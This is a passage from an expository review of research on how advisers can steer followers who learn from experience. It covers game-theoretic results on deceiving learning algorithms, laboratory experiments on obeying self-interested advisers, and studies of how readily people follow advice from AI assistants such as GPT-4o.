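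### Where the protection runs out

Low swap regret may take a long time to protect a follower. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a game in which the open-commitment value is 0, but a leader can still get r/ε per round from a follower whose average swap regret is r, as long as r is no more than ε. If ε is 0.01, the leader can still get 0.5 per round when r has fallen to 0.005. More signals also slow the follower down. Lin and Chen's bound for swap regret grows with the square root of the number of signals, so it is 5.6 times looser with 93 signals than with three.

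The cap also assumes that the follower has no private information. In auctions, where bidders know their own values, a seller can sometimes exploit even a bidder with no swap regret.

Groups of learning algorithms are harder to protect from manipulation than individual ones. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the owner of an online marketplace. They call the sellers jointly non-manipulable if the owner can do no better by changing its behaviour over time than by sticking to one strategy. With a single seller, a no-regret algorithm has this property exactly when it also has no swap regret. With several sellers who choose independently, it isn't enough for each to have no swap regret. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the group, but every seller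 has to use them, and the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. No fast method can provide the same protection in all games unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

Even when the cap works, the follower may not get what he wants, because the adviser may be able to get their favourite outcome by committing openly. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) simulates a game like Pat and Chris's choice of an evening out, in which each player prefers a different equilibrium. When a player with no swap regret met one using multiplicative weights, they were more likely to settle on the equilibrium that the multiplicative-weights player preferred.

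An adviser that doesn't already know its best policy may need many rounds to find it. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that the number of rounds needed to find the best open policy against some mean-based learners grows exponentially with the number of actions. The number grows much more slowly against learners with no swap regret, which are also the hardest to exploit.

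### Generous at first, selfish later

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, test a simpler trick on a follower that solves what researchers call a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler must find out which machine pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Their follower uses an "upper confidence bound" rule, which gives each action the score

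average reward so far + k × √(ln t / n),

where t is the current round, n is how often the follower has tried the action, and k measures its curiosity. It picks the action with the highest score. The added term is a bonus for uncertainty, so an action that it has rarely tried gets the benefit of the doubt.

Unlike an adviser who only talks, their leader makes choices that affect the follower's rewards. If we treat the follower's two actions as obeying and refusing, their main test game looks like this, with the leader's payoff first.

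| | Follower obeys | Follower refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is generous | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader is selfish | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader is generous for 1,000 rounds and then turns selfish. Obeying now yields 0.10 less per round than refusing, but the follower has tried refusing only once, when it earned nothing. With k = 0.2, the follower keeps obeying for about 3,500 more rounds, until its average reward from obeying has fallen from 1 to 0.57 and the bonus for refusing has grown to 0.58. Over those rounds, it earns about 350 less than it would have by refusing.

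The leader then goes back to its best open policy. After 200,000 rounds it has earned 150,188, compared with 95,009 for a simulated leader that used the open policy throughout. Kocabay and colleagues present this as a gain from deception, which is misleading because most of the difference came from the follower obeying more often after the trap had ended. The trap itself earned the leader only about 3,500. The best open policy is to be generous in one round out of 11, chosen at random, which gives the follower the same average payoff, 0.5, whether it obeys or refuses. The simulated follower obeyed the open leader only about 52% of the time. If it had always obeyed when the two options tied, the open leader would have earned 10/11 per round, or 181,818 in total, more than the deceptive leader earned.

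The paper's own theorem gives a stricter test. Deception beats open commitment if

(rounds in the trap) × (extra gain per round) > (rounds of preparation) × (cost per round).

Here the left side is about 3,526 × 1/11 = 321, and the right side is about 1,002 × 10/11 = 911, so the deception fails the test. The follower does better than under the open policy, because it gains 500 in the generous phase and loses only about 176 in the trap.

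A slightly less curious follower, with k = 0.15, would do worse. By the same formulas, it would stay in the trap for about 22,800 rounds. The left side would then be about 2,070, so the deception would benefit the adviser. The follower would gain 500 and then lose about 1,140 in the trap.

The theorem also requires that the leader can make obeying clearly the best action at first, and can later gain more from the follower's obedience than it could by committing openly. Many games don't meet these conditions. In randomly generated games, the deceptive leader earned 2,107 over 20,000 rounds, while the leader that committed openly earned 9,897. In simulated security games, the two earned almost the same amount.

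The follower also has a simple defence, which is to check for sudden drops in its rewards and start afresh after one. When it did this, it escaped the trap in three rounds, and the leader earned slightly less than the simulated open leader. A leader that stays selfish after the follower has escaped does much worse, and in the main test game it earned only 4,950 over all 200,000 rounds.

### Credibility that grows from attention alone

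The followers described so far learn from rewards. *Emergence of Leadership in Communication* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2017) comes closer to the compliance rule with a model that has no rewards or right answers and ignores the content of what is said. In its simulated discussion, each of 100 agents has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the others. An agent speaks when the agents it attends to have just said enough to prompt it. Each agent has a credibility score that falls by a tenth at each step and rises, whenever the agent speaks, by the total attention the others are giving it. The others then shift their attention towards whoever has just spoken, and shift it further if the speaker's score is high.

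After about 20 steps, a single leader has the full attention of all the other agents. In about 95% of runs, the leader is the agent with the most initial attention among those that happened to speak first. Small initial advantages grow because attention makes an agent more credible, which attracts more attention.

The result depends on whether agents compare speakers' scores with their own. In the version just described, they pay extra attention only to speakers with higher scores than theirs, and the leader continues to respond to everyone. If influence is strong enough in this version, outsiders generally can't install a leader by sponsoring one agent to speak as often as possible. If agents ignore their own scores, a sponsored agent always has a chance of taking over. The leader then listens to only one other agent, a helper whose score in one example is about 5, compared with the leader's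 500. If agents are also slow to reconsider whom they listen to, a small hidden group can steer the leader. An adviser that wants a particular outcome might therefore have little credibility of its own and work through someone else's.

In this model, advisers never recommend a sacrifice that followers could refuse, and their advice never leads to bad results that might discourage followers. The model shows how a habit of attending to whoever already has attention can produce a dominant adviser, but not how much such an adviser could get people to sacrifice.

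### Followers that overlook rare events

A follower that learns by making predictions may also ignore rare evidence. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, studies this in a game without an adviser. A long line of players move in turn, each seeing only what the previous player did. A player who cooperates loses θ, between 0 and 1, and each player gets 1 if the next one cooperates. Cooperation can continue if cooperating raises the next player's chance of cooperating by exactly θ, because the expected gain then equals the loss.

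To predict what the next player will do, players sort situations into categories, as a machine-learning program might. More categories make predictions more accurate, but each adds a penalty c for complexity. Suppose that players cooperate a share p of the time. Treating cooperation and defection as one category then adds p(1 − p)θ² to the average squared error, so players keep them apart only if

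p(1 − p)θ² ≥ c.

If θ = 0.5 and c = 0.04, p can't be more than 0.8. Above that, defection is too rare to get its own category, so players would expect the same response whatever they did and would have no reason to cooperate. If θ is 0.3, no cooperation can last. When θ can take many values and c = 0.04, cooperation can generally last at no more than two of them, so the overall rate of cooperation approaches zero as the number of values grows.

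The same arithmetic suggests how a follower might miss an adviser's occasional self-serving advice. Suppose the advice earns her a payoff of 1 in 95% of cases and 0.4 in the other 5%, when it serves the adviser. Keeping two estimates would reduce her average squared error by 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.6² = 0.017, which is less than the penalty of 0.04. She would therefore use a single estimate of 0.97 for all the adviser's advice. In the hand-worked example, a separate estimate for self-serving advice allowed followers to refuse the target.

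Spiegler suggests that the model could also describe people, who may prefer simple explanations of what others do.

### What simulated followers can show about people

A simulation can prove that something is possible. If a person learned exactly as these programs do, an adviser who knew what the simulated adviser knows could steer her in the same way. This refutes the idea that people are safe from manipulation if they ignore what others do and learn from their own results.

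People may not behave like these programs. Carissimo and colleagues say their model does not apply directly to humans, and they admit that no real adviser would know every follower's estimates. Their runs also lasted 10,000 rounds, equivalent to 20 years of commuting at 500 trips a year. Allahverdyan and Galstyan leave tests of their model against real groups to later work.

The results also depend on settings that researchers choose for convenience. Lowering the bandit follower's curiosity setting from 0.2 to 0.15 makes the trap last more than six times as long, and nobody has shown which value, if either, fits people. People might notice at once that an adviser had turned selfish, as the follower that checked for sudden drops did, or they might make excuses for it for years. The models apply more directly when the followers are programs, such as the pricing algorithms in a marketplace,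 because their owners can look up the learning rule and replace it. To test people, an experimenter could have an adviser turn selfish after a set number of good recommendations and count the rounds before participants stop following its advice.

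## Laboratory experiments: how people treat an adviser's record

Cooper and colleagues came close to this test in their joint-venture experiment with 690 participants at Florida State University. Each group had five investors and one adviser, who sometimes gained from advice that cost the investors money. The investors could watch the adviser's record grow over 20 rounds.

An investor starts each round with 7 points, which she can keep or invest. If she invests, she receives one point for each person who invests, including herself, plus the project's quality, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. Cooper and colleagues gave the adviser very different payoffs.

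| Quality of the project | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each investor, if all five invest | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Adviser, if all five invest | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adviser, if nobody invests | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before the investors choose, the adviser sees an estimate of the project's quality that is right 80% of the time. He then tells all five either "invest" or "don't invest". An investor who hears "invest" needs to know whether the project is good and whether the others will obey, because even the best project pays only 6 to someone who invests alone.

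The conflict is sharpest when the quality is 1. If all five invest, the adviser gets 8 more points than if nobody does, and each investor loses 1. The investors know this because they have seen his payoffs.

If investors always obeyed, an adviser who said "invest" at every estimate above 0 would average 9.47 points a round. One who also held back at an estimate of 1 would average 8.24. An adviser therefore needs a reason to hold back, and investors can give him one by refusing to invest for two rounds whenever he recommends a project that turns out to have quality 0 or 1. In a long game, two rounds are just enough:

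- Saying "invest" at an estimate of 1 raises his expected payoff in that round by about 7.4.
- It leads to a refusal 84% of the time, and two rounds of refusal cost him about 8.9, so he expects to lose about 7.5.
- With only one round of refusal, he would expect to lose about 3.9, and he would give the bad advice.

The prudent drivers used a similar threat against the court, but they reacted to disobedience. These investors react to bad results, so their threat also punishes an honest adviser whose estimate happened to be wrong.

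### Advisers who gave up profitable advice

The groups first played ten rounds without advice, and the share of investors who invested fell from 51% to 25%. The adviser then spent 20 rounds with the group and another 20 with a new group. Cooper and colleagues ran six versions of the experiment.

| Version | Groups | What was different | Result compared with the basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 21 | | |
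| Reported estimate | 23 | The adviser could also state his estimate, truthfully or not | No significant change in payoffs |
| Revealed estimate | 21 | Investors saw his true estimate after each round | No significant change in payoffs |
| Better estimates | 19 | His estimate was right 90% of the time | Adviser and investors earned more |
| Automated adviser | 16 | A computer said "invest" at every estimate above 0 | Investors obeyed less often |
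| Shared estimate | 15 | Investors saw his estimate before choosing | Investors earned more and obeyed about as often |

In the first four versions, 56 of the 84 advisers followed a consistent rule during their first 20 rounds. Of these, 12 said "invest" whenever a successful call would have paid them. Another 24 also held back at an estimate of 1, and 20 held back at 2 or higher. In groups that started with little investment, the advisers who held back only at estimates of 0 and 1 were more than twice as likely as any other type to earn above the median.

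Some of these advisers may have disliked giving bad advice. When they could report their estimates, 86% of the reports were true, although exaggerating would have helped them. But experience also made advisers more careful. Of the 15 who switched from one consistent rule to another when they changed groups, 12 became more cautious.

Advisers also seem to have kept giving self-serving advice where investors tolerated it. After a bad project, advisers who stuck to the most aggressive rule lost an average of 0.19 investors the next time they said "invest". Those without a consistent rule lost 0.61, and many of them seem to have started out aggressive and become more careful. The aggressive group is small, but the difference suggests that advisers' restraint depends on how their followers react.

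In the automated version, a computer gave the advice without that restraint. Investors followed it 67% of the time, compared with 80% for a human adviser in the basic version. They averaged 6.91 points, less than the 7 they could have had by never investing. The person in the adviser's seat earned 5.05, compared with 4.74 in the basic version, but this gain disappeared after adjusting for luck. The greedy rule therefore did no better in practice, although it looks better in theory. However, these investors knew that the adviser couldn't change what the computer recommended, which may have separately reduced their trust.

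### Past obedience or past results?

After every round, investors saw the recommendation, the project's quality and how many people had invested, so they had both a compliance record and something close to an accuracy record. The design doesn't vary the two independently. The two records also affect each other. For example, a project of quality 3 makes a profit if all five obey and a loss if only three do.

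One of Cooper and colleagues' analyses partly separates the effect of how many people invested from the effect of the project's quality. It predicts how many people will invest the next time the adviser says "invest". Each additional person who invested this time raises the prediction by 1.29, and a project of quality 0 or 1 lowers it by 0.68. The model allows for the number being limited to between 0 and 5, so the actual changes are smaller. The loss of trust after such a project is about the same size the second time the adviser recommends investing, but by the third it is smaller and no longer statistically significant.

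Taken at face value, these figures imply that a group in which all five people obeyed bad advice will be more obedient next time than one in which four people obeyed good advice, as the compliance rule would predict. But some groups may have been more willing to invest all along, for reasons the analysis doesn't capture. Their past obedience would then predict their future obedience even if nobody paid attention to the record.

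Investors care about more than whether the advice is true. In the shared-estimate version, they knew everything the adviser knew, so they learned nothing new about the project from his recommendation. About four of the five still followed advice to invest, as in the basic version. His recommendation was useful to them only as a sign of what the others would do, so his social credibility depended entirely on whether they expected one another to follow it.

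Advisers also kept their social credibility when they moved to new groups, whose members saw a table of each adviser's earlier decisions and results. Cooper and colleagues divided the advisers by how often they had recommended a project of quality 0 or 1 to their first group.

| Bad recommendations to the first group | Average number investing in the new group when he said "invest" |
|---|---|
| None | 4.08 |
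| One | 3.83 |
| Two or more | 2.92 |

An adviser who gave bad advice before might also give more of it now, which could make the comparison misleading. Cooper and colleagues therefore looked at bad advice that came from misleadingly good estimates, which were a matter of luck. This bad advice still made the new group less likely to follow the adviser. But the new investors may have been reacting either to the bad advice itself or to how often the first group had followed the adviser, because the bad advice had also made the first group less likely to do so.

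Letting investors check the adviser's estimate after each round made no significant difference, but improving his estimates did. Advisers whose estimates were right 90% of the time earned more, and so did their investors, even after adjusting for the smaller number of mistakes. Investors were somewhat more willing to obey these more accurate advisers, who were also bolder. An adviser can therefore gain a following by being known to be well informed, even when his interests differ from his followers'.

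### How sure people must be that others will obey

In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, 192 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played the traffic-light game against changing opponents. They played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. A computer drew the recommendations from a pattern that everyone knew.

| Pattern of recommendations | Average payoff if both always obey | Recommendations followed | Rate expected if people ignored the recommendations |
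|---|---|---|---|
| One goes and the other stops, or both stop (each of the three has a 1/3 chance) | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| One goes and the other stops | 6 | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| Both go 1/5 of the time; otherwise one goes and the other stops | 4.8 | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| Both stop 4/5 of the time; otherwise one goes and the other stops | 6.8 | 59.9% | 58.0% |

The last pattern would give the highest payoffs if everyone obeyed, but it isn't an equilibrium. A driver told to stop can be fairly sure that the other will stop too, so she does better by going. Participants learned this rather than simply obeying, and in the last five rounds they followed only 51% of the pattern's recommendations.

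The third pattern is the bad traffic light described earlier. People barely followed it, which is encouraging for anyone worried about harmful advisers. But they may have disobeyed because they doubted one another, whether or not they minded the low payoff. Let q be the chance that the other driver obeys, whatever he is told. A driver should go only if the other is at least 60% likely to stop. Under the bad pattern, a driver who sees green knows that the other also has green one time in three. She should therefore obey only if

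(2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) ≥ 0.6, that is, if q is at least 0.8.

Under the first two patterns, a driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so she needs q to be only 0.6. The bad pattern therefore requires more mutual confidence than people had. Given how often they obeyed it, going and stopping on green paid almost the same. The experiment can't rule out that people would have obeyed a harmful pattern more often if it had been easier to sustain.

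In an experiment by Cason and Sharma (2007), as Duffy and Feltovich describe it, participants in a similar game followed about 80% of recommendations that would benefit both players. They usually followed even more when they played against a computer program that always followed its recommendations. This also suggests that at least some people disobey an adviser because they doubt that the other player will follow the advice.

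In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (2024), Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues studied 96 people in a version of the game with these payoffs.

| | Driver 2: go | Driver 2: stop |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: go | 2, 2 | 17, 11 |
| Driver 1: stop | 11, 17 | 14, 14 |

In one treatment, the computer always told one driver to go and the other to stop, so each knew what the other had been told. A driver told to stop should obey if she thinks the other is at least 25% likely to obey, but a driver told to go needs that likelihood to be at least 75%, because going turns out very badly if the other driver goes too. Participants followed 88% of the recommendations to stop and 69% of those to go. Because most drivers stopped when told to, those who refused to go gave up about 1.5 points on average.

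In the other treatment, the computer sometimes told both drivers to stop, so a driver who heard "stop" didn't know what the other had heard. Obedience to "stop" fell to 75%. Overall, people followed 78% of recommendations in the first treatment and 72% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may also have had other reasons to stop, since stopping is the cautious choice and leads to an equal split if both drivers do it.

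A compliance record should help in such situations. Duffy and Feltovich found that participants were more likely to obey if obeying had worked better for them in the past than disobeying, but this explained very little of what they did. Participants kept the same policy of obeying or disobeying 65% of the time after a successful choice and 61% of the time after an unsuccessful one. But they met a new opponent each round and never saw how often the whole group obeyed, so they had a poor record to learn from.

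### Advisers with something to gain

Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, asked whether an adviser's stake weakens his influence. Pairs of students chose among three options. Each student got 6 points if both chose a, 5 if both chose b, 4 if both chose c, and nothing if their choices differed. Without advice, all 20 participants chose a. When the experimenter recommended b, 9 of 18 chose it.

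One sentence from someone with no record therefore led half the participants to a worse option. It also disrupted their coordination. If half choose a and half choose b, two people paired at random match only half the time and average 2.75 points each instead of a possible 6.

In a second game, a third person got 5 points if the pair both chose b, and nothing otherwise. The pair knew this.

| Who recommended b | Participants | Share choosing b | Share of pairs both choosing b |
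|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 61% | 33% |
| The third person | 32 | 63% | 31% |
| A neutral outsider | 32 | 81% | 75% |

The outsider's advice had an effect, but the third person's had almost none. This is surprising because players mainly needed to agree, and the third person's recommendation could have served as a signal just as well. Kuang and colleagues suggest that people judge advice by why someone gave it and also consider how others will judge it. They did not ask participants what they expected the others to do, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

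The evidence is thin. The difference between the two advisers is only just significant on a one-sided test. In a later round, 15 of 18 people who had first played the game without advice followed the third person. Kuang and colleagues excluded such rounds from their main comparison because the order of the games affected choices.

Even this adviser usually got the choice he wanted, although his advice had little effect. Many participants chose b without any advice, apparently because giving up 1 point each would give him 5. Revealing an adviser's stake can therefore make people sympathetic to him as well as suspicious. In the joint-venture experiment, investors knew the adviser's payoffs and still followed 80% of his advice. According to Cooper and colleagues' review of earlier work, Wilson and Rhodes found that a leader's suggestion helped people coordinate, but less so as the chance grew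 that she could gain by deceiving them.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of disclosure. To do that, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same self-interested adviser and tell only one group about his stake.

### When one refusal is enough

An adviser can fail even if most people follow the advice. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, used a game in which each member of a group chooses how much effort to make. Each member's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with their own effort. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, whatever the level, but higher shared levels are better for everyone.

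Let b be what each person gains when the lowest effort rises by one unit, and c what a unit of effort costs her. If f is the chance that any one of the others obeys a call for more effort, a person in a group of n should obey only if

fⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c/b.

For example, in a group of five with b = 6 and c = 5, f must be at least 0.955. If each person obeyed 80% of the time, as in the joint-venture experiment, all four of the others would obey at once only 41% of the time.

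Dong and colleagues chose payoffs that made high effort similarly risky. Without a leader, groups fell to the lowest effort level. Some leaders could then suggest an effort level, and others could set an example by choosing their own effort first. Once groups had a history of failure, effort rose only briefly after either kind of leader arrived. About 30–40% of groups that had a leader from the start kept their lowest effort above the minimum.

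The researchers also asked followers in advance how they would respond to each effort level the leader might suggest or choose. Many were willing to follow, especially when the leader acted first and when the group had no history of failure. But a sizeable minority always chose the lowest effort, and one such person is enough to waste everyone else's effort. Leaders were partly at fault too, because some did not make the effort they had asked for. Given the followers' answers, however, leaders would not have earned more by trying harder.

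Dong and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment by Weber, Camerer and others in which a leader spoke to the group once, after two rounds. This did not produce high effort in large groups either.

The advisers in the joint venture did better with groups that had stopped investing, probably because they didn't need everyone to obey. When a project's quality is 5, each investor makes a profit if at least three people invest. An adviser who waits for such projects can show the group that following his advice is profitable before he needs everyone to follow it. Cooper and colleagues thought advisers might rebuild trust this way and that reporting their estimates would help, but the reports did not significantly raise anyone's payoff.

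A few stubborn followers can stop an adviser with a harmful target if his plan requires everyone, but they make little difference if he needs only most of the group.

### Advice that changes and advice that never does

*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants had to judge an adviser without seeing any results. The 262 participants were recruited through Waseda University in Japan. A hidden pot contained either three blue balls and two red ones, or three red and two blue. Each round, the adviser drew three balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and told a guesser either that the pot was blue or that it was red. The guesser then named a colour. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, and the guesser did not learn whether she was right until the end.

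An unbiased adviser gains when the guesser is right. A biased one gains when the guesser picks a particular colour, whether or not it is right, and the guesser can't tell which kind of adviser she has. Even in games where the adviser is as likely to be biased as unbiased, the first recommendation is right about 57% of the time, because an honest one is right 65% of the time and a biased one 50%. A guesser with no other information should therefore always follow it.

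When the adviser might be biased, guessers with no other information followed human advisers only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow advice that had just changed, and also less likely when the adviser had been repeating the same colour for a long time. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that changes made guessers doubt the adviser's knowledge, while long repetition made them doubt his motives. This fits another version of the experiment, in which guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased. They were still less likely to follow advice that had just changed, but repetition no longer put them off. Guessers also followed advice somewhat more often when it came from a computer program whose rules they knew.

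These guessers grew suspicious of an adviser who never changed his advice, which makes it harder to push one target outcome over and over. In the hand-worked steering example, by contrast, each round of obedience made the next more likely. An adviser might avoid suspicion by occasionally recommending the other colour. Guessers whose advisers had switched colours more often were more likely to believe, at the end, that their adviser was unbiased. But each switch also made the guesser less likely to obey at that moment.

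Biased human advisers changed their recommendation 2.9 times on average in the first ten rounds, although theory predicts that they never would. It is unclear whether they did so to seem impartial. Unbiased advisers changed theirs 3.7 times, mostly because they gave too much weight to the latest draw. In about nine out of ten decisions, they named the colour that had come up more often in that round, ignoring what they had drawn before.

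In some games, guessers could also draw one ball of their own each round. These guessers didn't follow advice significantly less often overall, but they became better at rejecting wrong advice. In every version, guessers followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so their following it was some evidence that it was right. The difference was largest when they knew the adviser was unbiased. It was smaller when he might be biased and they had no draws of their own, so an outsider would have learned less from seeing them follow his advice.

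The guessers were students playing for a modest prize, and most versions had only about 20 of them. Each adviser had only one guesser, so nobody could follow an adviser just because others did.

### The experiment that is missing

In four of these experiments, followers had the following information about their adviser.

| Experiment | Whether others had obeyed | Whether past advice was good | The adviser's aims |
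|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Known |
| Duffy and Feltovich | Only their own past opponents | Yes, from their own payoffs | None; a computer used a known pattern |
| Kuang and colleagues | No | No | Known |
| Kamijo and colleagues | No | Not until the end | Uncertain, with known odds |

None of the experiments described here showed people only whether an adviser's past recommendations had been followed while independently varying the adviser's accuracy. We therefore can't tell from them whether people assume an adviser is good because others followed the advice.

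An experimenter could recruit four kinds of adviser, whose earlier groups had obeyed them either 90% or 30% of the time and whose advice had been right either 80% or 50% of the time. New followers would see only how often the earlier groups had obeyed, and would be told that those groups had no way to judge whether the advice was right. The experimenter could create these records without lying by making some of the earlier advice free to follow and some of it costly.

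Half of the new followers would then play a game in which they only had to match one another, while the other half would each try to find a right answer alone. Followers who understood the difference between these tasks would prefer the adviser with 90% obedience in the first and ignore the record in the second, while those using the compliance rule would prefer that adviser in both. To measure how large a sacrifice he could then get people to make, the experimenter could have him ask for slightly more each round until they refused, and compare the result with what happens when he asks for the largest sacrifice at once.

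## Experiments, surveys and usage data: why people follow AI assistants

A person may follow an AI assistant because its answers have been accurate, because other people follow it, or out of habit. Someone who follows it because others do is using the compliance rule, and someone who follows it out of habit is using a private version of that rule, based on her own past obedience. A person may also have no opinion of the assistant and find a particular answer convincing. All of these look the same from outside, so a high rate of following doesn't show why people follow.

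An experiment can separate the reasons people follow an AI assistant by changing one thing at a time, such as what they know about its accuracy. Surveys record what people say they did. Logs of real conversations show what people typed, but not what caused it, because no one randomly assigned some users to trust the assistant more.

### Popularity against accuracy

Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, asked people to solve timed mazes for a reward. Participants could pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect, and the researchers varied what they told people about it. Information about other people's earlier use of the algorithm affected participants' decisions to use it more than information about its accuracy did.

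Of the evidence on AI advice described here, this study comes closest to showing that people use the compliance rule where there is a right answer. Other people's purchases of the same help didn't make a participant's maze any easier, so the participants were in the position of the doctor's patients, not John's friends. But buying help differs from obeying a recommendation, and people can reasonably learn something from what others buy.

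Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm is equally likely to be good, helping in 80% of mazes, or poor, helping in 40%. Suppose also that 70% of people would pay for a good one and 40% for a poor one, because some of them can tell the difference. If eight people out of ten paid, each deciding independently, the odds that the algorithm is good rise by a factor of

(0.7/0.4)⁸ × (0.3/0.6)² ≈ 22.

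A report that the adviser had helped in six mazes out of ten would multiply the odds by only 0.8, while a report of eight out of ten would multiply them by 28. So popularity should sometimes count for more than accuracy, depending on the figures. Blind purchases, like the agreement of the guru's disciples, would be no evidence. To show that people misuse popularity, an experimenter would have to tell participants that earlier buyers had chosen blindly and see whether the participants still followed those buyers.

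Alexander and colleagues also measured bodily signs of mental effort. Participants who used the algorithm without any information about it put in little effort and did worse at the mazes. Those who used it after learning about other people's use were more engaged and did better.

People forecasting share prices are also more willing to use an algorithm if they learn that most earlier forecasters used it. But when people make a series of decisions with an algorithm's help, learning what their peers did can leave their average trust unchanged and instead change how much they respond to explanations and to feedback on their results. An adviser might therefore need both many followers and some good results to gain people's trust.

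### Advice from an assistant with a bad record

If people judge an assistant by its past performance, a run of absurd answers should make its next answer less persuasive. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They gave people in the UK everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning it would sell for $300 online.

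In their first experiment, 189 people considered six dilemmas. For each one, they read four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the generous choice, then rated what should be done on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the language model.

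The second experiment gave 490 people a chance to form an opinion of the assistant first. They answered a dilemma, then asked a program called AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on a third matter. One version of the program gave useful advice, while the other's advice was often absurd. When a participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the absurd version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the absurd version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50.

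Everyone then returned to the original dilemma and read advice that supposedly came from the same program. This time the advice was sensible in both versions, because the researchers reused passages from the first experiment. Their statistical model implies the following average changes in people's answers, with positive numbers meaning more generous answers.

| Final advice | After useful earlier advice | After absurd earlier advice |
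|---|---|---|
| Make the generous choice | +6 | +11 |
| Make the selfish choice | −18 | −18 |

The gap between the effects of generous and selfish advice was 24 points when the assistant had a good record and 29 when it had a bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% range, calculated from the published standard error, runs from the good record making advice 15 points less persuasive to 5 points more. A good record may therefore have helped a little, but probably not much.

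Participants nevertheless said they trusted the useful version more and would be more willing to follow it. People's stated trust in an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

The third experiment, with 663 people, used only the useful version of AdviceAI and varied how it supported its final, selfish recommendation.

| Support for the recommendation | Average change in people's answers |
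|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons, such as the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels | 7 points more generous |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and defer to it if it seems good enough. They cite an independent experiment by Krügel and others, who used a dilemma about sacrificing someone's life and also found that a short justification made no difference to how persuasive ChatGPT's advice was.

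People who behave like this are not using the compliance rule, because nobody in these experiments learned whether others had obeyed AdviceAI. They are not relying on an accuracy record either, so they can be steered in a different way. In the hand-worked example, the adviser had to build up credibility before it could get its target outcome. AdviceAI moved people towards the selfish choice immediately, even after telling them to dance. An adviser with such followers would gain little from building credibility first, but would have to make each recommendation look reasonable.

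The experiments may overstate this influence. For the second experiment, the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas where the same advice had already worked in the first. Participants were also judging what someone else should do, so agreeing with the assistant had no consequences for them. And three exchanges may be too few for trust to build up. After a single sensible answer, the average rating of the absurd version's advice rose from −33 to about 1, which suggests that participants' opinions of that version were still easy to change.

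### Answers that users can't judge

People can judge for themselves that potted plants won't make teammates work harder. Past performance may matter more for questions of fact, where a wrong answer can look as sensible as a right one. Some evidence suggests that people learn from an algorithm's successes and failures. Caltech's *Assessing Others* describes an experiment in which researchers scanned people's brains as they formed opinions of the expertise of humans and algorithms. When people had agreed with a judgment that proved right, the brain signal that accompanies a change of opinion was stronger if the judgment came from a human. When they had disagreed with a judgment that proved wrong, the signal was stronger if it came from an algorithm. People may therefore give algorithms less credit than humans for success and more blame for failure.

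However, users can learn from an algorithm's failures only if they find out about them. People sometimes accept an inferior recommendation from an algorithm because they assume that algorithms know more about the subject than they do. They rely on a general belief about algorithms' accuracy rather than on the record of that particular algorithm.

Even a true record of accuracy can mislead users if it comes from tests that did not involve users. A controlled trial led by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute examined how useful language models are to people seeking medical advice at home. Adlam reports in *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* that 1,298 British adults worked through ten scenarios written by doctors. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever sources they normally would. The models did far better on their own than when people consulted them. The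 University of Oxford warns that the models' advice to users could be inaccurate and inconsistent.

A user who trusted one of these models because of its test scores would be relying on evidence of accuracy, as Goldman recommends, but the scores don't measure how much the model would help her. Her own results would be a better guide, although someone with a single medical problem has few to learn from. The trial used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current assistants may do better.

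### How often people act on personal advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

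| What people discussed | Share who said they followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobbies or interests | 59.5% |
| A personal problem, when the assistant knew nothing about them beforehand | 73.6% |
| A personal problem, when the assistant had their personal details and survey answers | 77.7% |

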